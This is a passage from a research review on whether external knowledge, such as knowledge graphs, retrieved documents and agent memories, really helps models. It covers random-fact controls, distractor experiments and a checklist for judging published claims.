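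The improvement in the last row came from organising the same facts differently. The agent builds a small graph for each object, containing its current location and its sensible locations. For example, a dirty fork is on the floor but belongs in the dishwasher. The network updates its vector for the fork using only these facts.

In one game, an earlier agent correctly put a dirty singlet in the washing machine, then wrongly put a pair of slippers in there too. Tanaka and colleagues suspect that the fact about the singlet influenced the second move, because the agent condensed the facts about all objects into one vector. That fact was useful for the game as a whole but irrelevant to the second move, so a filter that selects facts once per game wouldn't have removed it.

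The best agent beat the one without common-sense facts by only 0.02 on hard games with new objects, which is within the variation between runs. The gap was much larger on easy games with new objects (0.91 against 0.78). Tanaka and colleagues didn't test the new network without common-sense facts, so the network's design may account for some of the gain.

### Reusing actions that worked

An agent can also retrieve its own past actions. In *Case-based Reasoning for Better Generalization in Textual Reinforcement Learning* (Atzeni, Murugesan and colleagues, 2021), the agent stores its most recent actions whenever it earns a reward, along with a compressed description of the situation. At each step, it looks up the most similar stored situation for every available command. It ignores matches below a similarity threshold and adapts the best remaining action to the objects at hand. If this doesn't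 produce a valid command, an ordinary neural agent chooses instead.

This combines a relevance filter with a fallback, and it helped much more than ConceptNet did. These are the scores on games with new objects:

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| With ConceptNet facts | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| With stored actions | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| With both | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

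The trained agent successfully reused a stored action on roughly 60 to 70% of its moves. One reason for the larger gain may be that rewards had already filtered the memory. Every entry led to a point in an earlier game, whereas a ConceptNet fact only has to contain the right words. The method also worked best with a detailed description of the situation. When Atzeni and colleagues described only the objects involved, the agent needed slightly more moves at every level.

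### Memories in language-model agents

Language-model agents now use similar memories for long tasks such as using office software and providing customer service. In a common method, a model turns records of past tasks into short written lessons, which go into the prompt for new tasks.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, measured the benefit and harm of such lessons separately. If $B$ is the majority outcome of three runs without memory and $M$ is the outcome of a run with it, where 1 means success, then

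$$\text{Gain} = P(M=1 \mid B=0), \qquad \text{Regression} = P(M=0 \mid B=1).$$

An agent doesn't act the same way every time, so even without memory it sometimes fails tasks it solved before. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had previously solved. The three existing memory systems they tested had similar or higher regression rates. A researcher who skipped the rerun would have blamed memory for all of those systems' regressions.

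To find out what the memories contributed, they looked at 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one and judged the cause:

| Judged cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent followed a lesson that was wrong | 70 |
| It followed a valid lesson that didn't apply to the task | 41 |
| It misused a valid lesson | 45 |
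| It followed one lesson although the memory held a better one | 28 |
| No link to the memory | 171 |

Lessons that didn't apply to the task account for 12% of the failures, and wrong lessons for 20%. In one case, a lesson wrongly stated that a household task ends once an object is next to a lit lamp, so the agent stopped too early. A relevance filter would have kept this lesson, because it was about the task the agent was doing.

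Their own system links each lesson to the record it came from, so that the agent can check it. It solved 90.2% of tasks on average, compared with 79.5% without memory, and had a regression rate of 4.5%. A version with the same lessons but no links scored 87.0%, with a regression rate of 6.5%. (For one of the eight test sets, these averages use a partial-credit score instead of the share of tasks solved.)

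Both versions give the agent all the lessons at once, up to three from each of 38 to 54 training tasks, without filtering them. Both still did better than an existing system that retrieves lessons by similarity to the task (81.7%). The systems also write their lessons differently, so the comparison doesn't show that filtering is useless, but well over a hundred short lessons evidently didn't stop the agent from performing well. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a much larger memory would need some form of retrieval.

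*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested irrelevant records more directly. In its tasks, the agent learns a fact in one session and needs it in a later one. For example, a customer might agree to a partial refund and ask for the money the next time. Without memory, agents never succeeded at these tasks. Mishra and Mishra then corrupted 10% or 30% of the memory with outdated, contradictory or irrelevant records.

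Irrelevant records had small effects, none statistically significant. The only significant loss came from outdated records at the higher rate, which lowered success by 25 percentage points in a system that combines a store of current facts with a search over old sessions. But each condition had only about 50 sessions, half of them dependent on memory, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of irrelevant records. It also covered only customer service and one small model, GPT-4.1 mini.

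Outdated facts reduced success even without deliberate corruption. When a fact changed between sessions, agents with a memory that overwrites old values succeeded in 75–100% of cases, depending on the type of task. Agents with a memory that searches old sessions succeeded in only 35–70%, because the search can return the old and new values together. Agents with both succeeded in 50–80%, so adding search results to the overwriting memory made performance worse. The outdated values resemble the true but out-of-scope statements in the MISLEADQA experiments, which also misled models by giving a value for the wrong date.

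Retrieving the right record also doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. The search-based memory returned the current value in 55 of these cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30. A manual check suggests that the automatic count somewhat understates how often agents used a value, for instance because it missed values they had reformatted.

Some memory systems also get worse as a language model keeps rewriting their contents. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested seven memory systems, and the performance of each fell from its peak in at least one setting. Prompt length doesn't explain the decline, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points.

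### Irrelevant documents, conversations and tools

Larger pieces of irrelevant text can do more damage. *Lost in the Noise* adds them to simulated customer-service tasks in which the agent has to use software tools. These are the scores on the retail tasks with a random document, a random conversation from another user, or a distractor that a language model wrote for the task:

| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Random conversation | Tailored distractor |
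|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 67.8 | 56.9 | 32.2 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.9 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53.9 | 42.6 | 41.7 | 24.3 |

A random conversation may do more harm than a random document because the task is also a conversation, so the agent can't easily separate the two. The pattern is less clear on a second set of tasks, about airline bookings, where Gemini scored 52 with nothing added, 40 with either kind of random text and 44 with a tailored distractor.

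*Lost in the Noise* also gives the models a search tool and a calculator to use over several steps. The models did better with these tools than without them when the input was clean, but worse when it contained any of the three kinds of noise. This may be because a mistaken conclusion from one step becomes part of the input for the next, which may lead the model to search for more material on the wrong subject.

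Tool descriptions also take up space in the prompt, and most of them are irrelevant to any one task. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a setup in which the descriptions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens. It also reports that accuracy fell by 10 to 16 points when a model was given 100 retrieved items instead of 10, even though the items nearly always included a right one. In *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), enlarging a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 didn't reliably help and sometimes lowered accuracy. The paper attributes this to near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions. Earlier studies summarised in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) found that models choose and call tools less accurately when the list grows or when similar tools are added.

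As in the text games, relevance can change from one step to the next. The test collection in *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) includes "premature" tools, such as a tool for updating a calendar event when the agent has not yet found the event's ID. A filter that compares tools only with the user's request would keep this tool because it matches the request.

### Irrelevant details in clinical questions

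Medical exam questions ask for a single decision, usually a diagnosis or a treatment, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of one irrelevant detail. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added a sentence to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each added sentence uses a term from a wrong answer in a joke, a metaphor or a remark about someone other than the patient. In one question, a man smells of alcohol and slurs his speech, and the added sentence mentions that his aunt's friend carries candy because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o counted the candy as evidence for hypoglycemia and wrongly chose that answer.

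The jokes and metaphors lowered accuracy by 2.2–17.8%, depending on the model, and the remarks about other people lowered it by 1.3–17.9%. General-purpose open models lost nearly 11% on average, while commercial models lost less than 4%. Reasoning models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the most robust. Neither medical fine-tuning nor an instruction to ignore irrelevant information made a significant difference overall.

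The exam format may exaggerate the effect. Exam writers seldom mention low blood sugar for no reason, so it is somewhat reasonable for a model that has learned from exam questions to treat every detail as a clue. In another question, GPT-4o called the added joke a "hint". Real medical notes contain many irrelevant details, and a model might interpret the same sentence differently there.

Vishwanath and colleagues also gave the models accurate, on-topic passages from a standard textbook, *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*. Most models did worse, with changes in accuracy ranging from a loss of 10.3% to a gain of 1.9%. Models that lost more accuracy with the textbook also tended to lose more with the added sentences, but the correlation was weak.

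In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) made the test harder by having a language model write eight sentences for each wrong answer and keeping the one that misled it most. Nine open models lost 19 to 32 points. This is close to a worst case, because few real notes contain a sentence chosen to mislead. Two doctoral students in epidemiology checked 100 of the questions and found none where the added sentence changed the correct answer.

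Hong and colleagues then tried to restore accuracy by masking a fixed set of attention heads that earlier work had linked to distraction. With the distractors present, this raised average accuracy across four models from 40.8% to 58.8%. But when the added sentence pointed to the correct answer, the same masks lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 32.9%. The masks made the models avoid whatever answer the sentence suggested instead of ignoring the sentence, which is a further reason for caution about the head masking that Kukreja and colleagues propose. Blocking all attention to the added sentence gave about 65% accuracy in both cases.

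Blocking a sentence requires knowing which one to block. For each sentence $i$ in the case, their method measures

$$a_i = m - m_i,$$

where $m$ is the lead of the model's preferred answer over its second choice, and $m_i$ is the lead between the same two answers with sentence $i$ blocked. The sentence with the highest $a_i$ does the most to support the model's current answer. In a question without a distractor, this may be the key symptom. The method therefore compares the model's internal representation of the sentence with that of the rest of the case, and blocks the sentence only if it fits much less well than the others do.

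Filtering with a check for fit raised the three tested models' accuracy on questions with distractors by 16.7 to 22.8 points and lowered it on the original questions by 1.5 to 2.1 points. Without the check, accuracy on the original questions fell by 7.9 to 10.2 points. Instructing the models to ignore irrelevant information again had almost no effect. One model's written reasoning labeled the added sentence a red herring but still used it as a clue.

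Whether the method is worth using depends on how common such distractors are. If it gains $g$ points on questions with a distractor and loses $c$ points on the others, it raises overall accuracy when the share of questions with a distractor exceeds

$$\frac{c}{c+g}.$$

This share is 7% to 11% for the three models with the deliberately chosen distractors, and 13% to 30% with the milder ones from Vishwanath and colleagues, where the gains were 5.0 to 10.7 points. The method also needs about 25 runs of the model per question. It requires access to the model's internals, so a hospital couldn't use it with a commercial model available only through an online service.

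## Testing whether a gain comes from the knowledge

A system may score higher with a knowledge graph than without one even if the facts in the graph don't help. Adding a graph usually also adds trainable parameters, lengthens the input and changes how the network learns, and any of these can raise a score. The random-fact control tests for this by replacing the matched facts with randomly drawn ones and leaving everything else unchanged. If the score stays the same, the gain didn't come from the content of the facts.

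### Six conditions

A complete test of a system with a relevance filter has six conditions. Comparing each row of this table with the row above it isolates one factor:

| Condition | What the model receives | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge | The task input only | – |
| Noise | Random numbers or meaningless text in place of facts | The extra network parts and the longer input |
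| Random facts | Real facts chosen without regard to the case | The general vocabulary and style of the source |
| Matched, unfiltered | All candidate facts for the case | The match between facts and case |
| Matched, filtered | The candidate facts that the filter keeps | The filter |
| Hand-picked | Facts that a person selected for the case | The headroom left for better retrieval and filtering |

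If $M$ is the score in each condition, the total gain is the sum of four differences:

$$M_{\text{filtered}} - M_{\text{none}} = (M_{\text{noise}} - M_{\text{none}}) + (M_{\text{random}} - M_{\text{noise}}) + (M_{\text{matched}} - M_{\text{random}}) + (M_{\text{filtered}} - M_{\text{matched}}).$$

$M_{\text{matched}} - M_{\text{random}}$ measures how much relevant knowledge helps, and $M_{\text{filtered}} - M_{\text{matched}}$ measures how much a filter adds. Papers often report only the total gain or leave out the condition that matters most. For example, KES was never run on its unfiltered graph.

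A filter also shortens the input, and dropping the same number of candidate facts at random would show how much of the benefit comes from the shorter input. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) keeps the number and length of passages fixed. Replacing distractors that compete strongly with the gold passage with weaker ones raised the share of replies containing the right answer by 7 points for Phi-2 and 9 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. At least for these two small models, the content of the distractors matters as well as the length of the prompt.

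Hand-picked facts give only a rough estimate of the possible gain, since the person choosing them often knows the answer, as in the tidying games. *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (2025) uses a similar upper bound for long answers, with no retrieval as the lower bound. It also gives every system the same number of passages and the same maximum answer length as the ideal case, so a system can't score higher just by writing more.

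### Random facts in fine-tuned models

*Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied the random-fact control to five systems that add facts to a pre-trained language model. K-BERT adds the facts as text, while ERNIE, KnowBert, LUKE and KeBioLM add vectors that represent entities. The researchers fine-tuned and tested each system with matched facts, then did the same with random ones. In some cases they also replaced the facts with random numbers (Gaussian noise). Across 12 datasets, the systems generally did about as well with random facts as with matched ones.

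K-BERT's results on medical records show how to read such a test. The task is to find medical terms in the text, and the score combines precision and recall. BERT alone scored 92.5, and K-BERT scored 94.00 with matched facts, 93.89 with random facts and 93.79 with noise. The gain of 1.5 points therefore breaks down into

$$1.50 = \underbrace{1.29}_{\text{noise} - \text{none}} + \underbrace{0.10}_{\text{random} - \text{noise}} + \underbrace{0.11}_{\text{matched} - \text{random}}.$$

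Matching the facts to the text accounted for 0.11 points, or 7% of the gain. That is less than the spread between runs, which was 0.18 with matched facts and 0.33 with random ones. If these spreads are standard deviations over the five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −0.3 to 0.5. The content of the facts could therefore account for as much as half a point, but probably not for most of the gain.

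The results for other systems and tasks look similar, with one exception:

| System and task | No added facts | Matched facts | Random facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-BERT, financial names | 86.1 | 87.49 ± 0.08 | 87.35 ± 0.19 |
| KeBioLM, disease names | 84.7 | 87.96 ± 1.05 | 88.57 ± 0.92 |
| LUKE, reading comprehension | 90.9 | 92.34 ± 0.09 | 92.39 ± 0.11 |
| ERNIE, types of entity (Open Entity) | 73.56 | 75.33 ± 0.41 | 75.37 ± 0.31 |
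| ERNIE, relations between entities (TACRED) | 66.00 | 63.79 ± 3.60 | 63.73 ± 3.64 |
| ERNIE, relations between entities (FewRel) | 84.89 | 87.87 ± 0.33 | 85.62 ± 0.26 |

The first column of scores is the least reliable. Fu and colleagues copied these baselines from earlier papers, so differences in training could account for part of the apparent gain. LUKE's baseline is BERT, although LUKE is built on RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT. These problems don't affect the comparison between matched and random facts, which the researchers ran under the same settings.

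The control also doesn't remove what ERNIE and LUKE learned about entities during pre-training, before the researchers changed any facts. This may be why they beat BERT even with random facts. The results therefore apply to facts supplied during fine-tuning and testing. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that adding knowledge during pre-training has had some success.

The added facts may work as data augmentation, meaning that small disturbances to the training examples keep a model from memorising them. Matched facts, random facts and noise all narrowed the gap between ERNIE's training and validation losses, which fits this explanation. A trained ERNIE model also made the same prediction more than 99.6% of the time when the matched facts for a TACRED sentence were replaced with random ones.

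On FewRel, though, matched facts beat random ones by 2.25 points, far more than the spread between runs. Fu and colleagues report this in an appendix and warn that the facts may give away the answer. The task is to name the relation between two entities, and the labels correspond to relations in Wikidata. ERNIE's entity vectors are built so that the difference between two entities' vectors approximates the vector of their relation, so subtracting one from the other could reveal the label. The content of the knowledge mattered here, but perhaps only because the system could get the label without understanding the sentence.

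### A smaller graph as a remedy

Fu and colleagues argue that the models treat facts as noise because the graphs are too large and complicated. Their remedy uses a small graph of general concepts, built from Wikidata's entity types and WordNet. For a sentence about Grumpy Cat, an internet celebrity, the system adds "(Grumpy Cat cat animal)" to the end of the text. These are the results with BERT:

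| Dataset | BERT alone | Matched concepts | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FewRel | 84.89 | 87.34 ± 0.06 | 83.43 ± 0.62 |
| TACRED | 66.00 | 66.54 ± 1.36 | 61.04 ± 8.84 |
| Open Entity | 73.56 | 75.47 ± 0.44 | 75.09 ± 0.53 |

On FewRel, matched concepts raised the score by about 2.5 points and random ones lowered it by about 1.5. The 3.9-point gap is good evidence that the model used the content of the facts. It is weaker evidence for pruning, because ERNIE had already shown a gap on the same dataset and scored slightly higher with its much larger graph. Besides pruning the facts, the remedy also gave them to the model as text instead of vectors.

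A separate experiment used the same text method with ordinary Wikidata triples on FewRel and Open Entity. The gap between matched and random facts generally shrank as the researchers added more triples to each sentence. This result supports adding fewer facts, but it doesn't show that general concepts work better than specific ones.

The TACRED result is much less certain. With random concepts, the spread between runs was 8.84 points, so the standard error of the 5.5-point gap is about 4 points. A single failed run could produce a gap of this size. On Open Entity, the 0.38-point gap is smaller than the spread in either condition.

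Fu and colleagues also tried the remedy with ChatGPT on 50 TACRED examples. ChatGPT answered 44 correctly without added triples, 44 with ordinary Wikidata triples and 46 with concepts. The two extra correct answers could easily be due to chance, and the researchers did not test random concepts.

### Fine-tuned and prompted models compared

Most of these models date from 2019 to 2021, and large language models that read facts in a prompt may behave differently. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, tested both types on identifying which of 19 human values, such as security or tradition, a sentence from a news article or manifesto expresses. Their knowledge base contains 58 short texts that define the values and explain how they differ. For each sentence, the system adds either the two most similar texts or two random ones.

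They call the gain from random texts "priming" and the further gain from matched texts "targeting". The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Model and input | Priming (random − none) | Targeting (matched − random) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned, whole document | +0.027 | +0.003 |
| Gemma 3 12B, prompted, one sentence | +0.008 | +0.013 |
| Gemma 3 12B, prompted, sentence and neighbours | 0.000 | +0.024 |
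| Gemma 3 12B, prompted, whole document | +0.001 | +0.020 |

The fine-tuned model got nearly all of its gain from random texts, while the prompted model benefited mainly from relevant ones. Gemma's prompt already contained a one-line definition of every value, which may be why random texts added so little.

Even randomly chosen texts are somewhat relevant here, since every text in the knowledge base is about the values that the model has to recognise. DeBERTa sees the same 58 texts many times during training and may learn the definitions from them, whichever sentence they accompany. That would be a real use of knowledge, but it wouldn't require retrieval. Yeste and Rosso didn't include a noise condition, so data augmentation could also explain the gain.

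DeBERTa was retrained with random texts, using three random seeds. If the texts were changed only at test time, a model trained on matched texts might do badly simply because it had never seen random ones. Gemma wasn't fine-tuned on the task, so changing its prompt was enough.

### Changing the graph after training

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, did change the facts only at test time. They trained question-answering systems with ConceptNet, froze them and then damaged the graph. These are the accuracies for a system called MHGRN on two sets of multiple-choice questions:

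| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| No graph (separate text-only model) | 53.4% | 62.0% |
| Original ConceptNet | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| Relations swapped between edges | 53.4% | 67.3% |
| All but ten edges deleted | 51.0% | 67.6% |
| Graph's output vector replaced with zeros | 54.0% | 66.4% |

On OpenBookQA, deleting almost the entire graph removed only 0.4 of the 6 points gained. The trained system evidently didn't need the facts to answer the questions, although training with a graph may have helped it. On CommonsenseQA, the same deletion removed the whole gain, which is harder to interpret because the loss could come from missing facts or from input unlike the training data. So when researchers change facts only at test time, they learn more if the gain remains than if it disappears.

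*RAG-GNN* (2026), which adds retrieved documents to a biomedical graph network, measures the share of the gain that disappears when retrieval goes wrong:

$$\Delta = \frac{M_{\text{proper}} - M_{\text{changed}}}{M_{\text{proper}} - M_{\text{no retrieval}}}.$$

A $\Delta$ of 1 means the whole gain disappears. Random retrieval gave 0.16, so 84% of the gain remained. The paper nevertheless concludes that the model "depends on real document content". Replacing the documents with zeros gave 0.38, so 62% of the gain remained without any document content. Most of the improvement probably comes from the network's design or training.

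### Counting links instead of reading facts

A model can also depend on a graph without using the individual facts as its designers intended. *GNN is a Counter?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examined graph networks that answer common-sense questions, including QA-GNN, by pruning the parts that training doesn't need. Pruning removed the vectors representing the concepts and, in QA-GNN, the input for relevance scores, without reducing accuracy. Information about relation types was much harder to remove.

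This suggested that the networks were mainly counting links. To test this, Wang and colleagues counted how often each type of link occurred in the graph for each answer option, such as an AtLocation edge from a question concept to an answer concept. A small network turned these counts into a score without using the names of the concepts, and they added this score to the language model's score for that option.

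They also built Graph Soft Counter, which learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each type of link and adds up the weights across the graph. It has about 3,000 trainable parameters, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN's graph module. All of the systems below use the same language model, RoBERTa:

| System | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa without a graph | 68.7% ± 0.6 |
| QA-GNN | 73.4% ± 0.9 |
| Simple link counts | 74.1% ± 0.1 |
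| Graph Soft Counter | 74.5% ± 0.4 |

On OpenBookQA, Graph Soft Counter scored 70.3% and QA-GNN 67.8%, though QA-GNN's results varied by 2.75 points between runs. On the official CommonsenseQA test, Graph Soft Counter scored 76.2% and QA-GNN 76.1%. Simple counting therefore matches the more complicated networks but doesn't clearly beat them.

The counts come from facts matched to the question, and they raised accuracy by more than 5 points, so this result doesn't suggest that the graph is useless, as the K-BERT results did. The right answer may have more links, or different ones, to the concepts in the question than the wrong answers do. CommonsenseQA's questions were built from ConceptNet, which makes such a pattern more likely. Graph Soft Counter also did best with only the concepts mentioned in the question and answer, so it gained nothing from expanding the graph.

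The main counterargument is that harder questions need more than counting. Yasunaga and colleagues had made this case for QA-GNN a few months earlier, using logical queries such as who is the president of a European country that has never held the World Cup. Answering this means combining several conditions, one of them negative. QA-GNN did significantly better on such queries than a language model without a graph network, but the comparison didn't include a counting model, so it doesn't show that QA-GNN was doing more than counting. Wang and colleagues' critique is also limited to the benchmarks they tested, and they leave open whether a better network could reason over a graph.

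### When the control itself misleads

Replacing the facts in a language model's prompt with random text can itself affect the model's answers. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) reports that random documents often changed a model's internal state more than relevant ones did. Random documents seem to make instruction-tuned models more likely to refuse questions they could answer correctly without any documents. A model can therefore do better with matched facts than with random ones even if the matched facts don't help, so the test also needs a condition with no facts.

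Comparing scores with and without the added knowledge can also mislead if the prompts differ in other ways. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, first found that triples from Wikidata lowered scores on questions needing three or four steps, then retracted the finding. The prompt with triples had told the models to use only the provided facts, while the prompt without them had allowed the models to use their own knowledge. When both prompts included the restriction, the triples raised the score by 0.27 on three-step questions and 0.15 on four-step ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The four-step result comes from only 12 questions and isn't statistically significant.

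Two other errors in the same project show how easily a false effect can arise. Prompts with 25 triples scored 0.737 and prompts with only the triples needed for the answer scored 0.591, but the two conditions contained different questions. On the 77 questions they shared, the scores were 0.737 and 0.752. In a comparison of strict and permissive instructions, the result depended on the program that extracted answers from the replies. The strict instruction lowered the score by 0.045 with one setting of that program and raised it by 0.039 with another, and both differences were statistically significant.

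Canedo's better-controlled test kept the number of triples at 50. Some were needed for the answer, and the rest concerned related entities. Replacing the rest with triples from an unrelated question changed the score by only 0.003, while removing the needed triples as well lowered it from 0.579 to 0.005. The first replacement did make the models' citations slightly less reliable, as the share of cited triples that matched one in the prompt fell from 0.914 to 0.888.

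### Separating the passage from memory

When a language model answers correctly with a gold passage in its prompt, it may have used the passage or remembered the answer. *PRGB Benchmark* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases by changing the facts. The test, also called the Placeholder-RAG benchmark, contains 3,887 English and 3,387 Chinese samples based on triples about well-known entities.

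For each triple, a language model writes a document with a placeholder where the answer belongs. The benchmark then inserts different values of the same type, such as several dates, and changes the correct answer to match. In the main experiments, each model answers every question three times, with a different value each time, and its score is the average. For a question with a single answer, a model that ignores the document and always gives the same remembered answer can be right at most once.

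On around 30% of the questions, the Qwen2.5 models were right with some inserted values and wrong with others, though nothing else changed. A benchmark that used one value per question would have marked each of these as simply right or wrong.

The benchmark also varies how closely the distractors resemble the gold document. Weak distractors are about entities from a different group, moderate ones are about similar entities, and hard ones contain general information that may conflict with the specific answer. On the Chinese questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 95.3% with five weak distractors and 80.8% with one weak, three moderate and one hard distractor. Qwen2.5-72B fell only from 95.6% to 92.9%. Both sets had five distractors, so the drop comes mainly from their content.

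A high score shows that a model uses the passage, but not that it can tell when a passage is wrong. Many of the inserted values are false, and a model gains points on the benchmark by accepting them. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tested the opposite case by giving models passages that support common misconceptions, and a standard RAG system answered only 15.0% of the questions correctly. Scores also depend on how replies are marked. Tan and colleagues check replies for certain key words, so GPT-4 models lost points when they gave the month and year of a date but left out the day.

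### Checks for a published claim

A reader can check most of these points from a paper's tables and appendices. The most informative come first:

1. Find the score without outside facts. The researchers should have measured it themselves, with the same base model and training. A baseline copied from another paper can be off by more than the claimed gain.
2. Look for random facts in equal number and of similar length. If the model was fine-tuned, it should have been retrained with the random facts. For a model that only reads a prompt, changing the prompt is enough.
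3. Compare the gap between matched and random facts with the variation between repeated runs. The number of test questions matters too: at 80% accuracy on 500 questions, the standard error is already 1.8 points.
4. Read the prompts, including the limit on answer length. An instruction to use only the supplied facts has to appear in every condition or in none, and a tight limit can cut off correct answers. The reported benefit of random passages largely disappeared when researchers changed these settings.
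5. Make sure that every condition uses the same questions and that the scoring program can read every form of answer.
6. Check whether the facts, or the person or model selecting them, had access to the correct label.
7. Look for separate scores for the filter and the task. The filter's recall and precision show what it kept, and the task score shows whether this helped. A filter can improve on the first two without changing the third.
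8. See whether something simpler does as well, such as counting links or dropping the same number of facts at random.
9. Compare the result with hand-picked facts. If even those add little, a better filter won't help much.
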